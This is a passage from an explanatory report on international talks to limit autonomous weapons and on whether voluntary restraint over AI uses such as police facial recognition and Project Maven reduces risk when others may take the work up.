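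The second ban would cover weapons that target people. A tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, but nobody may attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Software would have to recognise that change in the soldier's status from a gesture or a body lying on the ground. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces would adopt them and that criminals and terrorists would get hold of them.

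The remaining autonomous weapons could attack only *military objectives by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to its ordinary route. An autonomous weapon might still have the bus on its target list after the troops have left.

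Under these rules, a navy could keep its missile-defence gun as long as the gun was predictable and fired only at military objects. The rules would not apply to homing drones whose operators pick the target, or to software that only recommends targets. Excluding such software leaves a large gap if officers approve its recommendations in seconds. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a German news report, notes that the elements agreed in September leave out AI target selection of the kind the Israeli army used in Gaza.

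Campaigners want a treaty soon, with much the same prohibitions. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW, before armies come to depend on these weapons. In August, one of the three, the coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted over 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them members of the CCW. By early September, the count was 76, including 70 of the 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

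### Why the military powers object

The United States wants to build on existing law. At the September meeting, its delegate proposed working out in more detail how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and what states should do to comply. The delegate wanted states to spend several years on this, with separate groups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about each country's practice.

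One argument against a ban is that the rules protecting civilians already apply to every weapon. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon into a crowded market already breaks the law. New prohibitions would mostly matter where an attack would otherwise be lawful, for example against enemy soldiers in an empty desert, and armies don't want to give up lawful attacks.

The existing laws of war are hard to apply to a weapon that selects when to strike. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. With an autonomous weapon, they may have to do all this before they know where it will strike. Austria's delegate warned that without new rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

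A 2023 Pentagon directive also uses a vague phrase, requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but it had not been released by late September, IANS reported.

Russia openly opposes a ban. Its delegate told a UN committee that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and does not need to be adapted (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). Russia repeated this position in September 2026. It called human control important for obeying the law, but said that each state should decide what form that control takes, which would commit states to very little.

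China's position is less clear. In a short statement in September, it supported further rules for new technologies within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not specify whether the rules should be binding. In a 2018 position paper for the same talks, China had listed the features of the weapons it thought the talks should address, including acting without human control throughout a task, being impossible to stop, and learning in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop, so a ban on weapons with all these features would require China to give up little. China abstained when a UN committee voted on autonomous weapons in October 2026. In November, however, it was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's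 reporting.

Several other countries with advanced arms industries are cautious. Türkiye does not want the talks to lead to a binding treaty, and rejects the idea that human control means constant direct control at every stage. India warned against stigmatising new technology. France and Germany have made more flexible statements, although Antena 3 lists them among the opponents of binding rules. France said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate. According to HeadTopics, Germany's foreign ministry was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and did not rule out supporting something weaker.

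These objections changed the experts' text. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, IANS reports. They removed requirements that people review AI-identified targets before an attack and that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or the ability to explain and trace what a system did. The text still affirms that obeying the law requires human control and judgment. Austria and Panama, which both wanted a treaty, complained about the cuts at the September meeting.

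### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Russia argued in its 2024 statement that autonomous weapons could perform much better than human operators and make errors less likely. The United States had also cited precision as a possible benefit, according to Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*, a Reuters report from 2021.

Soldiers kill civilians by mistake, often when they are tired or afraid. A machine doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, so it could wait until it was surer of its target. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

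But a weapon can aim precisely at the wrong target. The ICRC worries mainly about whether software can identify lawful targets, which better aim does not solve. To support the Russian claim, an army would have to compare its weapon with soldiers in the same situations, including ones where people surrender or the enemy uses civilian cars. The Russian statement includes no such comparison.

A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose human crews carry out 100 strikes a day and hit the wrong target in 5 percent of them, or five times. If autonomous weapons hit the wrong target in only 2 percent of strikes but let the army carry out 1,000 a day, they hit the wrong target 20 times. These figures are invented, but armies want automation partly because it lets them attack faster.

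The removal of "predictable" and "reliable" from the September text also weakens the case. A government that expects its weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers should have little trouble accepting a requirement that they be reliable. It might still fear that opponents would use undefined terms to challenge weapons that work well, but the experts could have defined the terms in an annex or left the definitions to later talks.

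### A drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators and other experts found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, a civilian product suited to image recognition, and no parts for remote piloting, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article that draws on The New York Times. They concluded that the operators had programmed the drone to fly to the area, where its software reportedly chose what to hit.

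The missing radio parts support this account, since without them nobody could have steered the drone at the end. But one side in the war examined the wreckage. A person could also have loaded a picture of the station or its position before launch, and outsiders would need to see the software to rule that out.

The law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. But if the machine chose the petrol station, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended to hit it, and might have to prove recklessness instead. The Red Cross's proposed limit on targets would make the case simpler, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature. Sending an autonomous weapon to attack one would break the rule whatever its operators had hoped to hit. The Red Cross also proposes a ban on targeting people, but that might not apply, because the software may have been looking for a building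 or a vehicle.

This was probably not the first attack of its kind. A 2021 UN report suggested that an autonomous drone might have attacked people in Libya. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, campaigners say drones that can strike by themselves have appeared in a few conflicts, but armies have not deployed them widely. Both sides in Ukraine use weapons with some autonomy. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while people still decide whether to strike.

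### How the November conference ended

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. The one in December 2021 ended without treaty negotiations, so campaigners put their hopes in the next, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. They wanted to finish within a year, while the United States proposed five years of work on a document without legal force.

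The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. On the first day of the conference, Russia kept it from adopting an agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Diplomats later told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the US delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

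The members reached a compromise on 21 November. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, conference president Julien Thöni of Switzerland said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

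Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The group finally has instructions to produce an instrument, but the countries that stopped a treaty in November can stop one again in 2028.

About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press. The Red Cross put support at 163 states, counting those that voted in October for a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly. That resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, and a country could vote for it without agreeing to a binding treaty or a short deadline. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained. The General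 Assembly includes every UN member and decides by majority, so five opponents could not block the resolution, but it doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate.

Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as countries did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch points out that states have agreed on treaties in as little as 15 months. South Africa wants negotiations but prefers to stay in the CCW because it fears that splitting the talks between several forums would deepen divisions. India values the CCW for including the major military powers. A separate treaty could have stronger rules, but those powers could refuse to sign it.

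### A pledge without legal force

Military powers have also been reluctant to sign non-binding agreements. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on responsible military use of AI, but only 35 signed its declaration. Asia Financial reports that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while the United States and China did not. The declaration's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Countries would share information about their oversight only where national security allowed.

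About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document after earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Yasmin Afina, an adviser to the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe also made some hesitate, so opposition to the principles doesn't fully explain the low count.

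The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In this game theory problem, two sides would be better off if both showed restraint, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. For example, two armies might both prefer that neither had drones that hunt soldiers. Each may still build them, because it would gain an advantage if the enemy had none and avoid a disadvantage if the enemy had them.

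The dilemma applies more strongly to some proposed rules than to others. An army has reason to test its weapons for reliability even if its enemy does not, because an unreliable weapon might turn on its own troops. It gives up much more by renouncing a weapon that works. This may be why governments find it easier to agree on testing than on a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### The ban on blinding lasers

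The CCW's consensus rule has not always prevented it from banning a weapon. In October 1995, its members adopted a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently.

The protocol allowed most military lasers. Armies could still use them to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this sometimes blinded someone by accident. Its members gave up only deliberate blinding, a cruel effect that few commanders needed because they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. No army depended on blinding lasers. The United States had been working on lasers that could damage eyes, but the Pentagon changed its policy only weeks before the protocol was adopted.

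The laser ban depends on what a weapon was designed to do. The experts rejected that test for autonomous weapons, probably with good reason, since a drone built to hunt tanks may also be able to hunt people. But a definition based on capability would cover some of the ships, aircraft and air defences that armed forces already rely on. Autonomy is also useful in many kinds of fighting, particularly when jamming cuts a weapon's link to its operator.

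A violation of the laser ban would probably also be easier to recognise than a violation of a ban on autonomous weapons. Doctors could examine soldiers with burned retinas, and investigators could look for the laser. An autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a remotely piloted one, and the evidence that it was autonomous may be in software that was destroyed when the drone crashed.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

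In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only one decision, which leaders already reserve for themselves. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

Neither leader had to give up an existing military advantage. If a computer launched an attack by mistake, the enemy's retaliation could destroy the computer's own country, so each side has a strong reason to keep a person in charge even if the other doesn't. By contrast, a drone that misidentifies a truck endangers the people nearby, and its owner may hardly notice.

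The agreement was also easy to reach because it required little. The two leaders issued a political statement that included no inspections and no definition of human control. It does not clearly prevent AI from analysing warnings of an attack or recommending a response. In 1985, Henry Thompson doubted that anybody could judge such a warning sensibly within eight minutes. A president who relied on a machine's analysis would still comply with the statement, because the president would be making the decision.

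Biden has since left office, and the statement does not legally bind his successor. Xi and Trump met during the week of the Geneva conference, and the United States said that they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. An agreement on that would extend the principle from nuclear weapons to weapons that armies use every day. But the US delegation in Geneva still would not commit to a binding treaty, and a renewed promise about nuclear weapons would not settle whether a drone may choose its own targets.

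## Does avoiding a use reduce risk if others go ahead?

A treaty can bind many countries at once, but a company, city or army that gives up a use of AI usually decides alone, and others remain free to carry on. *Substitution* occurs when others take up a use that one party has given up. With enough substitution, giving up the use achieves nothing or even makes matters worse.

### A simple model

Suppose a company gives up a use that carries a risk r, such as the expected number of people its system would injure each year. If others take up a share s of the work and their version is k times as risky, they add back a risk of s × k × r, so the net reduction is r(1 − sk).

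If others take up 80 percent of the work and are as careful as the company (s = 0.8, k = 1), the total risk falls by a fifth. If their version is one and a half times as risky (k = 1.5), the total risk rises by a fifth, to 1.2r. With k at 1.5, avoiding the use reduces the total risk only if others take up less than two-thirds of the work.

Work counts as substitution only if others do it because the company stopped. A rival that would have sold its own software anyway does not cancel the benefit of the company's restraint. But that benefit may be small if a single failure anywhere could harm everyone. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent, and it falls only to 61 percent if one developer stops.

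The model leaves out the benefits of the use. If others take up 80 percent of the work, the public may keep most of those benefits, but the company that stopped gives up all its profit from the use for only a modest reduction in risk.

The model also leaves out delay. If others need two years to build a replacement, then over ten years they replace an average of 64 percent of the work instead of 80, and the risk falls by 36 percent instead of 20. Lawmakers could use those two years to pass a rule that binds everyone. The company's decision may also lead a rival to stop. If the rival is equally risky and others replace 80 percent of both companies' work, the reduction doubles.

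A company that wants to go ahead can always assume that its rivals are more careless, which would make k greater than 1. Some companies are more careful than others, but if every company assumes this about its rivals, some of them must be wrong.

### Cities that banned facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a database and returns the closest matches. Police use it to find suspects, and a false match can put an innocent person in jail. Robert Williams spent 30 hours in jail after a false match in Detroit, as Morales and Gutierrez (2026) recount in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*.

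In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), departments could not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the software or information that came from it. Private businesses could still use the software. About 18 cities had bans on police use by the end of 2020, and five more passed them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

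Many of these bans left police other routes to facial recognition results. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of them and found that in six cities, officials thought police could still use results from other agencies or from businesses. Pittsburgh's law exempts software that another government body runs. A council member who voted for it under protest said, "This does not stop facial recognition." Portland, Oregon, closed one of these routes by also banning the technology in shops, restaurants and other businesses open to the public.

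San Francisco's police got around the city's facial recognition ban despite its broad wording. In 2020, they circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun, and a regional intelligence centre outside the city's control sent back a name from its own software. The police said several officers had already recognised him. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the police later admitted getting around the ban six times and blamed two officers for most of the violations. Secure Justice, the group that sued the city in 2024, says there were more than six.

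Whether that amounts to a failure depends on how many searches the police would have made without the ban. According to Ban the Scan's campaign page *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, New York's police made over 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, or at least 5,500 a year. San Francisco has about a tenth as many residents, so at New York's rate its police would have made about 2,750 searches in the five years after the ban. Even if they borrowed 20 times as many searches as they admitted, s would be only about 4 percent. This estimate is very rough, because San Francisco's police might always have searched less often than New York's, but it suggests that a ban can prevent most of the use even if police sometimes get around it.

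A facial recognition search may be riskier when police ask another agency to run it than when they run it themselves. Milwaukee's police had no facial recognition system, so they asked other agencies to run searches, and they had no internal procedures for doing so. An officer who asks a colleague at another agency for a favour may leave no record for a defendant's lawyer to find. But if police under a ban requested a tenth as many searches as they would otherwise have run, and each was three times as risky, the ban would still remove 70 percent of the risk.

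Police have also borrowed other kinds of surveillance data. Austin, Texas, cancelled its contract for 40 cameras that read licence plates, but its police then got plate data from two neighbouring cities, according to Straight Arrow News' *Austin residents thought the police stopped using Flock cameras. They were wrong*.

### When crime rose

Some governments gave up their bans openly. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), homicide reports in New Orleans rose 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two, and the city's police said they needed every possible tool. In July 2022, the city council again allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations, with new safeguards. That year, Virginia replaced its statewide ban on local police use, approved only a year earlier, with a set of rules. The Security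 Industry Association, whose members sell security equipment, welcomed such changes in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022).

New Orleans's police then worked with a private camera network that used facial recognition. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the police announced a suspension shortly before The Washington Post published an investigation. The city's chief public defender complained that the usual safeguards on police and prosecutors disappear when a private organisation runs the system. Supporters said the network had contributed to a steep drop in crime.

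Researchers disagree about what facial recognition does to crime. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found that police solved a significantly smaller share of crimes after full bans, with no difference between races or genders. A study of 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020, summarised in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), linked police use of the technology to fewer homicides and less felony violence, and found no added racial disparity in arrests for violent offences. But in an undergraduate thesis, *Facing the Facts*, Taliaferro (2025) found no significant change in most kinds of crime after eight bans in Massachusetts, though property damage rose and car theft fell.

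If Kim and Joo are right, police probably did not get around the bans simply by borrowing their neighbours' results, because they would then have solved as many crimes as before. However, most bans took effect around the time of the pandemic and the 2020 protests against police violence, which may have disrupted police work more in the cities that chose bans. The three studies also concentrate on crime and arrests, so they don't show how many false arrests the bans prevented.

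In 2026 some cities still have bans. Ban the Scan lists San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis. San Francisco's voters loosened the limits on police surveillance in March 2024, and 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the city's ban no longer has much effect. Secure Justice's lawsuit was still pending in July.

Milwaukee's police stopped using facial recognition in February, a day after residents testified against it for more than three hours. Members of the commission that oversees the police had only just learned that the department was still borrowing the technology. The commission had been considering an order to stop (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The police chief imposed the ban voluntarily, so a later chief could presumably lift it. In Erie County, New York, a new law bans most private businesses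 from collecting biometric data and sets fines of up to $5,000 a day (Boston 25 News, *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back*).

### Three companies stop selling to the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling facial recognition. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, Fortune (2020) reported, and Microsoft announced a similar pause. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress had not passed them when the year ended, and Amazon extended the pause indefinitely.

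Police had many other suppliers. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* reports that Clearview AI had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada, and that the Japanese company NEC supplied 20 agencies. Joseph Pisani, of the Associated Press, said most departments bought from lesser-known firms. These figures suggest that a department that lost Amazon as a supplier could easily replace it, so s may have been close to 1. They do not show that any department switched, since many already bought from those other firms.

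The replacement could also be worse for privacy. Clearview built its database from pictures it collected on the internet, so its customers can identify people who have never had contact with the police. Amazon's customers searched photo collections they supplied themselves.

Amazon's pause covered only the comparison of faces in criminal investigations, and Consumer Reports pointed out that Amazon had not promised to stop working with federal clients such as the FBI. When a government disclosure later mentioned the FBI and Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in it indicated a violation of the pause, because the software does many things besides analysing faces. A former employee alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to police in the UK, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Amazon says it has kept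 its promise.

Amazon's pause on police use of its facial recognition software lasted longer than New Orleans's ban on the technology, but it probably prevented less use. A police department that loses one supplier can buy from another, whereas a department under a ban has to break the rule or find someone the ban doesn't cover to run the search.

### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When Google's role became public in 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not be in the business of war. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still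 do other work for the military.

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles it had pledged to follow.

The civil-liberties site Privacy SOS praised Google for a rare decision to put ethics ahead of profit and urged Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon paused those sales two years later, during nationwide protests, so Google's example probably had little influence.

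Other companies took over the work on Maven. Palantir became a main supplier, and the project grew from analysing video into a system that helps officers find and choose targets. In May 2024, the Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. For this project, s was therefore close to 1 in the long run. Google's exit may have delayed the work, but there is little public evidence of a delay. Outsiders also cannot tell whether k was above or below 1, because Google never built the later system.

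OpenAI's policy also banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said some national security work, such as protecting software, fitted its mission. That December, it agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve defences against drones.

Google removed its list of forbidden uses in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the model's terms, they feared that k would be well above 1 if less democratic countries led instead. This concern is reasonable but doesn't explain why Google itself had to take on weapons work that other American companies were already doing.

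By July 2025, Google and OpenAI had Pentagon agreements as large as Anthropic's, so the Pentagon had other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms in 2026.

### Technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often hold back from valuable technologies because they find them dangerous or distasteful. She disagrees with the view that somebody always builds a useful technology in the end, although Project Maven might suggest it.

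Grace's examples include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), genetically modified food, and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists working on early gene splicing paused some experiments and then agreed on rules for them. Countries have barely pursued genetically modifying humans, even though it might make a country more competitive and no international agreement prevents it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

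Incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* tries to estimate what people give up by not pursuing some technologies. It values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. It estimates that not deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines meant losing a similar sum and 100,000 to a million lives. These estimates show that people can resist very large incentives, but may be wrong to do so.

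AI Impacts had investigated only three of its cases of resisted temptation, the third being nuclear power in some countries. It describes the others as plausible. Restraint is only partial in several cases, since American companies frack on a huge scale and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Because the list also leaves out technologies that people feared and built anyway, it shows that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

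### Must everyone race?

Many people think of AI development as an arms race with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Grace argues that the incentives change if building AI might destroy both sides. In one of Grace's examples, a side loses one unit by building, and takes ten units from the other side if it builds alone. But if either side builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses ten units instead. The table shows one side's average result.

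| This side's choice | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | −6 |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

Each side now does best by doing what the other does. If each expects the other to hold back, neither gains by building, so they need confidence in each other more than self-sacrifice.

The answer depends on the chance of catastrophe. With these payoffs, a side should always build if that chance is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. In between, it should do what the other side does. Grace invented the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little. But a government that puts the chance at 5 percent and one that puts it at 60 percent would face different incentives, even if they agreed about everything else. For an ordinary military or police use, where most of the harm falls on other people, the user may have a strong incentive to go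 ahead however dangerous it is.

### Why AI may be harder to leave alone

Most of Grace's examples are physical things that take time to build. A nuclear power station takes years to build, costs billions and is easy to see. But anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them in hours, and a licence does little to stop someone determined to misuse them. Targeting software may also run in the same data centre as invoicing software, so an outsider can't tell them apart by looking at the building.

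AI may also pay off faster than nuclear power did. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post that draws on its history, argues that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Politicians would then find it harder to build support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. The commenter adds that accidents might still turn the public against AI.

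This reply to Grace is strongest for uses of existing models and weaker for training the most advanced ones, because training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make or afford. Grace's suggestions include limiting the supply of computing power through regulation, trade policy or the sellers' own choices.

### When does restraint last?

The cases suggest that restraint is more likely to last when people can recognise the forbidden act, few suppliers can make it possible, users have a good alternative, many people fear the act or find it disgusting, and someone can check compliance. The table compares four cases on these conditions.

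| Condition | City bans on facial recognition | Google's weapons pledge | Gene-edited babies | Countries that rejected nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable act | Hard to spot in an investigation | Unclear for software with many uses | Clear | Clear |
| Few suppliers | No | No | No, many laboratories have the tools | Yes |
| Usable alternative | Ordinary detective work | Other customers | Embryo screening for many diseases | Other fuels |
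| Shared revulsion or fear | Public divided | Strong among some staff | Widespread | Strong after accidents |
| Way to check | Police records, where they exist | Little from outside | Medical and genetic tests | Easy |
| Result | Some bans survive, with evasion and repeals | Under seven years | One known team broke the norm | Decades in some countries |

Shared revulsion or fear is the best-supported explanation for restraint. It has largely held back the editing of babies' genes without a worldwide treaty, and a similar disgust helped diplomats ban blinding lasers. Facial recognition never provoked as strong a reaction. In a 2022 survey that Taliaferro cites, 46 percent of US adults thought police use was a good idea and 27 percent a bad one. This weaker opposition left bans on police use vulnerable when murders rose. But people rarely feel revulsion at something they badly want, so these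 cases can't fully separate the effect of disgust from that of low demand.

There is moderately good evidence that, for a ban to work, the banned act must be recognisable and somebody must be able to check for it. The Markup describes Miami arrest reports that mentioned only "investigative means" when police had used facial recognition, and even defence lawyers did not know. In Milwaukee, a commissioner had to ask the police directly whether they were still using it. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that cases involving the technology were still before the courts there in September. Inspections can prevent secret evasion, but they could not have saved New Orleans's ban, which the council reversed in public.

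The evidence that having alternatives helps people keep avoiding a use is only suggestive. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, although the extra air pollution killed people. Police in New Orleans could rely on ordinary detective work but did not think it was enough. Google had many other customers in both 2018 and 2025, but it still did not keep its pledge.

The number of suppliers seems to matter mainly when the suppliers themselves hold back. The police and the Pentagon could replace the companies that refused them. Many laboratories could edit an embryo's genes, yet nearly all refrain. None of these cases shows what happens when the only capable suppliers stop together. Only a few companies have the models and computing power to automate AI research at the largest scale, so that use comes closer to this situation than police software does. But if one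 company stopped alone, its rivals could still hire its researchers and win its customers.
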